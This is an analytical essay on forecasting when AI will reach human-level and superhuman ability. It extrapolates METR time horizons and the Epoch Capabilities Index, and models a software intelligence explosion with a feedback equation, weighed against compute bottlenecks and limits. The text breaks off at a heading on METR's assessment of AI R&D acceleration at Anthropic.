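Forecasters with earlier AGI dates have done better on this kind of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which half expected human-level AI by 2030, and found that its median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is modest evidence for early dates, since the group could be right about test scores and still wrong about how soon high scores lead to human-level AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

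## Extrapolating measured AI ability

Forecasters who start from the price of computing have to guess how much computing a mind needs. Many now avoid that guess by extending a curve of what AI systems can already do. Cotra predicted progress in chips, algorithms and budgets separately, but forecasters who extend the curve don't have to, because all three push it upward.

Extrapolating AI ability requires a suitable unit of measurement. Most benchmarks give the percentage of problems an AI solves, which can't exceed 100. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that the best score on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. A forecaster can extend that trend to estimate when the test will stop being useful, but not when AI will match a programmer.

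### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the ceiling by measuring difficulty in human working time. The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
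2. An AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the AI's chance of success falling as tasks get longer for humans.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

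In early 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, but only 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. But even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

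Clark lists the leading models' time horizons as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press coverage reporting that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

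### From 12 hours to a work year

Turning this trend into a date takes a starting level, a threshold and a doubling time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose the threshold is a task that would take one person a 2,000-hour work year:

2,000 / 12 ≈ 167 ≈ 2^7.4

The horizon therefore has to double about 7.4 times. At four months per doubling, that takes two and a half years and gives a date of mid-2028, while at seven months it takes a little over four years and gives mid-2030. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

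| Threshold | Doublings needed | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 1.7 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| Two work weeks (80 hours) | 2.7 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | May 2030 | July 2033 |

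METR's November result for the work week fits the faster column somewhat better, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

A task-length threshold much lower than a work year might be enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people routinely divide a year-long project into smaller pieces but can hardly split an hour of debugging between them. If every long project can be split into shorter tasks, AIs that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. That would move the date from mid-2028 to early 2027. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

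**The success rate.** An assistant that fails half the time is no substitute for an employee. If h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with task length, a formula from METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives slightly different figures for Opus 4.6 than Cotra does: 14 hours at 50% success and only one hour at 80%. Starting from the one-hour figure, a work year is 11 doublings away instead of 7.4, which moves the dates to late 2029 and mid-2032.

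Requiring higher success rates delays the dates far more. Todd's two figures imply a β of about 0.53, and putting p = 0.98 into the formula then gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. Reaching a work year from there takes nearly 18 doublings, which moves the dates to early 2032 and mid-2036. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, usually because errors are serious or hard to spot. The 30-second figure is very rough, though. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates because a few faulty tasks could change them completely.

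Another approach is to ask when AI will be as reliable as people, who also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI still succeeds more often than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend suggested human-level horizons in 2026 or 2027. Success rates for both AI and humans fall as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross. When the curves are close together, a small improvement in the AI can move the crossing point a long way, so I would expect a fast doubling time even if progress were steady.

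Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the horizon reaches a work year in December 2027, only about seven months earlier than with steady doublings. But the infinite series of doublings takes 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2031.

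An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. It would mean that task length no longer limits the AI, which could happen if it learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough to keep working indefinitely. Todd reports that many people expect this, but a reader replied that junior programmers who master multi-week tasks don't automatically learn to run multi-year projects as well as senior ones. The doubling time could also shrink because AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this is happening at Anthropic.

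### How solid the trend is

Cotra's forecasts are a useful test of the method. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. The work-week result in November suggests that her January forecast was too low and her March forecast perhaps too high.

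Her 12-hour starting point had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range alone means a work year could be reached anywhere from October 2027 to December 2028.

The doubling time seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A factor of 2.3 equals only about five months of progress at the faster rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

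A tenfold increase in task length may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AIs and finds that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models moved through this easier range between 2023 and 2024, so the growth in task length probably exaggerates their progress in those years. This doesn't explain the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, because difficulty increases fairly steadily in that range.

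### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's test covers mostly software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after AI systems max out the easier ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how this works for a similar index of mathematics tests. Each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, each AI has an ability θ, and

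chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. This allows comparisons between AIs that never took the same test, as long as results from other AIs link the tests. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable. Fable scored further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 did above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score was also above the trend Epoch had earlier estimated, which was about 14 points a year since September 2024.

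### Which curve predicts best

In its April 2026 study, Epoch compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of ability: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from a programming test called WeirdML. Epoch took the logarithm of METR's horizon first, so a straight line on that measure means the horizon is growing exponentially.

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data not used to fit it. Epoch fitted the curve to the early results, measured how far off its predictions were over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated. It also checked whether dropping a few data points would change which curve performed best.

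Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because WeirdML allows an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

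The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Two straight lines imply one change of speed in 2024 and steady progress since, whereas a hyperbola reaches infinity in a particular year. Over six months the two can look almost the same, and Epoch found that several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures. Its study is good evidence that progress accelerated, but not that the acceleration will continue. METR had earlier compared curves on data up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola.

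The faster rate might also end. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for correct answers. Developers could multiply their spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't do so indefinitely. METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown yet.

### AI as a series of S-curves

A 2025 study reached the opposite conclusion. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, argue that AI advances in waves, each of which follows a logistic curve until a new idea starts the next. They add the waves together:

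L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For wave i, aᵢ is the total it contributes, mᵢ is the year when it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. L(t) is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems in records covering 1950 to 2023. As a check, the same kind of curve was fitted to the number of AI papers posted online between 2008 and 2023, and to data on graphics chips and internet users.

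AI had two booms, each followed by a slump, before a third began with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In Jin and colleagues' fit, this third wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The history is a fair reason to expect some levelling off, but the data can't support the dates. The number of notable systems doesn't measure ability, because one new model can do more than a hundred earlier ones together. The data also stop in 2023, just before the estimated midpoint, so the ceiling is very uncertain. If progress continues past 2040, a forecaster could always make the model fit by adding a fourth wave.

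Evidence since then mostly counts against them. If AI ability had grown fastest in 2024, progress should have slowed by now, but METR's and Epoch's measures both accelerated around that year, and the ECI was above its trend in late 2026. Jin and colleagues could reply that reasoning models were the breakthrough that started a new wave. That would save the theory, but the 2035–2040 dates would then be irrelevant. The predicted decline is too far away to check yet.

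### When the tests run out

A time horizon is only reliable if the test includes tasks that the AI fails. By Cotra's count, METR's old set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the resulting estimate was "extremely noisy". METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours measured with that set was unreliable.

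Todd tried to get around this by estimating the horizon of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, from its scores on other tests. He got about 40 hours at 50% success, longer than any task in METR's set, and about six hours at 80%. In May, METR measured the 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, about half his estimate.

Writing longer tasks helps, but finding people to do them is expensive. In January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take. For a month-long task, a forecaster may therefore be comparing an AI's result with a guess about how long a person would take.

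### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and knowledge of earlier work. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result rather than relying on automatic checks. The professionals METR timed were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

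The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, AIs designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

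Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap from data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research. For the best models of September 2026, he converted ECI scores into an expected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The companies' central estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

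These ratios are probably too large, since the 26.7 hours is a conversion rather than a measurement, and everyday work may include requests that nobody could complete. But even a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. If ability on real work grew as fast as ability on tests, forecasters could add that delay to their dates. Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than the charts predicted between June and October. If so, the delay keeps getting longer. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but I think this slower growth is the most serious problem for dates based on METR's trend.

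Differences between fields add to the uncertainty. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several powers of ten. A tenfold difference in horizon corresponds to 13 months of growth at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

### No score that means AGI

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Its main advantage is that people can picture a year of work, even if they disagree about whether an AI that can do a year's work is an AGI. But METR warns that doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over to it. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

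The ECI doesn't have even this much of a threshold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If so, a straight line on one scale could be a curve on another, and neither would be the true shape of progress. At 14 points a year, the ECI record would rise from 174 to 198 by mid-2028, the same increase as from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. Nobody knows whether an AI that scored 198 could run a company or would just be better at tests.

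## When AI improves AI: from feedback to a date

Extending a curve of measured ability works only while the forces behind it stay roughly the same. Good's intelligence explosion is a reason to expect them to change, because AI systems would be doing the research and would get better at it as they improved. But his argument doesn't include a time scale. A machine might take a week or a century to design a better one, and each improvement might be larger or smaller than the last.

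Researchers have tried to estimate the time scale with an equation from the economics of innovation. Most apply it to software alone, because a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the use of AI tools in AI research as the early stages of the loop, while others find it about as mundane as replacing paper with spreadsheets.

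### The feedback equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use two quantities. A is the quality of AI software. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computing, A has tripled. E is research effort, the effective amount of work that people and AIs put into improving the software. The equation is

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

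The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A larger β means that each further percentage point of improvement takes more effort.

While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

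growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β), where c = k^λ

Writing ε for λ − β and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1 + ε)

This has the same form as von Foerster's population equation, so if ε is positive, A reaches infinity after a finite wait:

T* = 1 / (ε · g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is negative, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each month, and it never becomes infinite.

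Most authors describe the threshold with the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It exceeds 1 exactly when ε is positive. If r is 1.2, doubling research effort eventually improves software by slightly more than a factor of two, which provides slightly more than twice the effort for the next round.

The step E = kA is easier to defend for efficiency than for intelligence. Twice as many copies of the same AI do roughly twice the work if they can divide it up, but nobody knows how many average researchers equal one researcher who is twice as clever. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and suggests treating it as a lower bound, because the AIs could also spend some of their time making their successors more intelligent.

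### From a 4.5-month doubling to 16.7 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. For the starting pace, they use an estimate that better software alone halves the computing needed to train a given AI every 4.5 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate when a curve with these values reaches infinity:

g = ln 2 / 4.5 = 0.154 per month

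T* = 1 / (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months

If ε is 0.1 instead, the same calculation gives 1 / (0.1 × 0.154), or about 65 months. The table also includes two cases without an explosion. The values of r assume that β stays at 1.01.

| ε | r | Software quality after one year | After two years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 26 times | no value | 16.7 months |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 7.7 times | 101 times | 65 months |
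| 0 | 1.00 | 6.3 times | 40 times | never |
| −0.20 | 0.80 | 4.8 times | 16 times | never |

Li and colleagues present their figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts of AI development. The figures are durations, counted from the point when AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's trend to estimate that by mid-2028 AI might complete research projects that last several months. If research were also fully automated by then, Li and colleagues' mathematics would put infinity in November 2029 with ε at 0.39, and in November 2033 with ε at 0.1.

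Chan and colleagues calculate when progress would be ten times as fast as today, rather than when it would become infinite. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. With ε at 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up comes after about nine doublings, or 17 months. This is close to Li and colleagues' 16.7 months to infinity only because the two teams use the 4.5-month doubling time differently. Chan and colleagues use it as the length of the first doubling. Li and colleagues use it as the pace on the first day, and since the pace then picks up, their first doubling takes 3.9 months. On Chan and colleagues' schedule, infinity comes after 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up.

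With a smaller ε, the same acceleration also requires far more room for improvement. The growth rate is proportional to A^ε, so A must rise by a factor of 10^(1/ε) before progress becomes ten times faster. That factor is about 370 when ε is 0.39 and ten billion when ε is 0.1.

The starting pace may be too slow, however. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI produces about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher one working day. Chan and colleagues conclude that, if expert-level AIs need about as much computing to run as today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier AI companies employ thousands. If suddenly adding so many researchers only doubled the starting pace, every wait in the table would halve.

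### How researchers estimate r

Chan and colleagues took their exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI. The method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If effort doubled while software quality quadrupled, r would be 2.

Ho and Whitfill first measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress slows down.

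They also tried measuring effort from OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers between 2022 and 2025. Computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. Since about two-thirds of the research money went on computing, they gave it two-thirds of the weight. They put the growth of software quality at 1.1, which means that it tripled each year. Dividing output growth by input growth gives

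r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So one reasonable measure of effort gives an explosion, while another falls just short of one. The rate of software progress matters as much. Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at one doubling every 4.5 months, or more than sixfold a year. At that rate, the OpenAI estimate of r rises to about 1.6.

Neither measure of effort is very good, because ideas move between fields and between universities and companies. Language models, for example, use a design feature called residual connections that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Including academic research would probably raise r, because academic effort has grown more slowly than the companies'. But companies were also using far more computing each year, and some of the gains that researchers credit to better software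 may have depended on it, which would make the true r lower.

Even an exact value of r would not determine the date, because T* depends on ε, the difference between λ and β, which can vary while their ratio r stays the same. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data can't determine the individual exponents well and hope that the ratio is more reliable. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, ε falls to 0.28 and the wait grows from 16.7 to 23 months.

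### A distribution instead of a date

The equation treats progress as smooth, but research produces separate ideas at unpredictable times. In Li and colleagues' model, each idea improves the software by a certain percentage, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as the software gets better. The model still explodes if r is above 1 and never does otherwise, but the date now has a probability distribution, whose width depends on how much each idea improves the software.

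| Improvement from each idea | Average time to infinity | 5%–95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Nobody has measured the typical size of an idea. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), attributes most past efficiency gains to many small changes. If that continues, the narrow ranges near the top of the table apply, and most of the uncertainty comes from r.

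In this model, forecasts don't become relatively more precise as the explosion approaches. Each idea speeds up everything after it by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a smaller copy of the whole. With doubling-sized ideas, the average time left is 4.2 times the current doubling time, and the 5%–95% range is from 2.1 to 7.1 times. That means 10 to 32 months when software doubles every 4.5 months, and roughly two to seven when it doubles every month. The range in months gets shorter, but its ends still differ by a factor of more than three, even for someone who knows all the constants. A government that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted to be 95% sure of finishing in time, would have to start while the doubling time was still at least 5.6 months, which is longer than the 4.5 months at which the calculation begins.

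Uncertainty about r has a larger effect. Li and colleagues chose a distribution that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gave a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Including the cases that never explode raises the median to a little over two years. Even among the cases that do explode, the average wait is infinite, because the wait grows without limit as r gets closer to 1.

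An observer might also recognise the acceleration too late. Li and colleagues imagined one who knows the initial pace and exactly how much each idea would speed things up, though real observers know neither. The imagined observer has to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% error rate. If each idea improves software by 1%, this takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves ten months. If each idea doubles it, this takes 17.3 months and leaves less than two.

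### Why a delay removes the infinity

So far, we have assumed that each improvement helps with the next one instantly. In practice, a company has to train a new AI before that AI can do research, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay, so that today's research effort depends on the software of three months ago. With this delay, growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, whatever the value of r.

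During any three-month period, the AIs doing the research are ones that the company had already developed when the period began. There are finitely many of them, so they make finite progress.

A can still grow so fast that someone living through it might not care that it stays finite. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that is a thousand times better than at the start becomes a million times better in about six months, and a trillion times better about six months later.

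Ord reaches the same result more generally. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that a singularity requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. If each trip takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, the total time is finite, and a singularity is possible even if each trip adds only a fixed amount of ability. If the nth trip instead takes 3/n months (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on), the total grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the gains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs and experiments. That could extend the acceleration, but Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

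The equation must therefore have failed by the time it reaches infinity. It assumes that any number of researchers can work at once, so a large enough workforce could finish any amount of research in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, not by several powers of ten. And r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

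The equation can still be useful, because it could be accurate while software improves 370-fold and progress becomes ten times faster, even if it is wrong about the final two months. T* is best read as an upper limit on how long the equation can hold.

Companies could also delay or prevent the infinity by giving their AIs other work. Permanently assigning half of them to safety research, for example, would lengthen the wait from 16.7 months to about 44. To prevent the infinity altogether, companies would have to keep raising the share, to 47% when software is ten times better than at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times better, which would make growth exponential.

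### Feedback through the rest of the economy

A software loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself could still be part of a larger loop that does. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that help one another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help them develop software. Besides this technological feedback, there is economic feedback, because a more productive economy has more money to spend on research.

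Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

The six-year forecast is in one way sturdier than the 17-month one, because it doesn't require r to exceed 1 in software alone. If the number of chips also grows, a shortage of computing power is less of an obstacle. But the wider loop depends on more things, including how quickly companies can build factories and how much of their extra income they spend on research. The six-year figure also depends on the simulation's assumptions and, like T*, marks the point where the simulation reaches infinity, which something would prevent in reality.

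Genewein and colleagues go further and ask how AI could become superintelligent with or without such a loop. By superintelligence they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four routes from AGI, which could run in parallel:

- developers keep scaling up the same kind of AI;
- a new kind of AI replaces today's;
- large numbers of AIs work together and are collectively superintelligent;
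- AI improves AI.

Only the last of these is the feedback loop. The report estimates that effective computing, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, close to the rate measured since Cotra's forecast. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years, enough to run more than one copy of every AI running today for each living person.

So superintelligence could still arrive through steady scaling even if r is below 1. The report gives no date for this because nobody knows how much ability the extra computing would add. It forecasts that hyperbolic growth, if it occurs at all, will bend into an S-curve well before infinity, at a point nobody can yet identify.

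### Scarce computing for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If an AI company suddenly had a million times as many researchers but no more chips, it would soon have a long queue of untested ideas.

Ho and Whitfill calculate how much this could matter if computing contributes two-thirds of research effort, in line with its share of the budget, and its supply stays fixed. The feedback then works only through the remaining third, so r falls to a third of its estimated value. Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

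In that calculation, more researchers always help to some extent. If labour and computing are harder to substitute for each other, there is a limit to how much extra researchers can speed up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which a lower value of ρ means that one input is a poorer substitute for the other. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which would still fit about 30 years of progress into one. A software-only loop would also have to make up for the lack of growth in computing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast just to keep AI improving at the recent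 pace.

The usual reply is that better software makes experiments need less computing, so the same chips can run more of them. Whether this helps depends on how large the experiments have to be. In earlier work, Whitfill and a colleague found that labour could replace computing fairly easily if small experiments are enough, but hardly at all if researchers must test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest AIs. In the second case, more efficient software lets companies train larger AIs, and useful experiments have to grow with them.

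Researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large AIs from very small ones, and better AI researchers might get better at this, but nobody has shown how far the method can go. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. Until somebody runs that experiment at a large enough scale, limited computing power is the strongest reason to doubt any date based on software feedback alone.

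### Harder ideas and stubborn tasks

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Researchers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 even though their productivity fell eighteenfold, because companies paid for more and more research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

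The equation already includes this effect. With β at 1.01, software that is ten times better needs about ten times as much progress per unit of time from its researchers to keep growing at the same percentage rate. The explosion happens because the number of AI researchers grows even faster than the difficulty. Refuting the prediction of an explosion therefore requires showing that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate than AI can add researchers.

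Thorstad has a better argument against assuming that this balance will last. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the intelligence explosion by pointing to Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over other people led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one favourable moment early in a field is little evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. The same applies to r, which researchers have estimated from a short period of rapid progress. How serious this is depends on ε. For progress to become ten times faster, the balance has to hold while software improves a few hundredfold if ε is 0.39, or ten-billion-fold if ε is 0.1. Current data are no guide to whether it would hold through a ten-billion-fold improvement.

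He also points out that a process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Once only a hundredth of the work is left, for instance, the process can run up to a hundred times faster. Researchers don't yet know which tasks will be automated last, or how long they will take.

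### Limits to intelligence

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would lead to runaway growth. He pointed out that an AI could improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If its first improvement adds 50% of its original intelligence, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on, it never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

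This is more pessimistic than the feedback equation with any value of r, because even when r is far below 1, the equation lets software improve without limit, though more and more slowly. It also doesn't match the record so far. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year for the past decade, so the gains have not been shrinking as Walsh's example requires.

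Another of Walsh's arguments, which he considered one of his strongest, was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns, and that deep learning had not improved deep learning. This was a fair argument in 2016. Chan and colleagues report that AI has since beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem, and that an automated system has produced a research paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

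His remaining arguments concern ultimate limits. Physical laws restrict any computer, no program can solve every case of some problems, and others take impossibly long to solve exactly. People may be wrong about which problems are that hard. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems. But some limits must exist, and Walsh says we have little reason to assume they are all far above human intelligence.

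The limits on software improvement matter more for some values of ε than for others. If software could become at most a thousand times better than it is when AI takes over the research, a tenfold speed-up would be possible with ε at 0.39 but far out of reach with ε at 0.1.

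## The speed-up measured in 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

The feedback equation doesn't predict when AI will take over AI research. Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how close AI companies were to that point, based on product releases and what the companies chose to publish. Then METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and its findings led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, in some cases to 2027.

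### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

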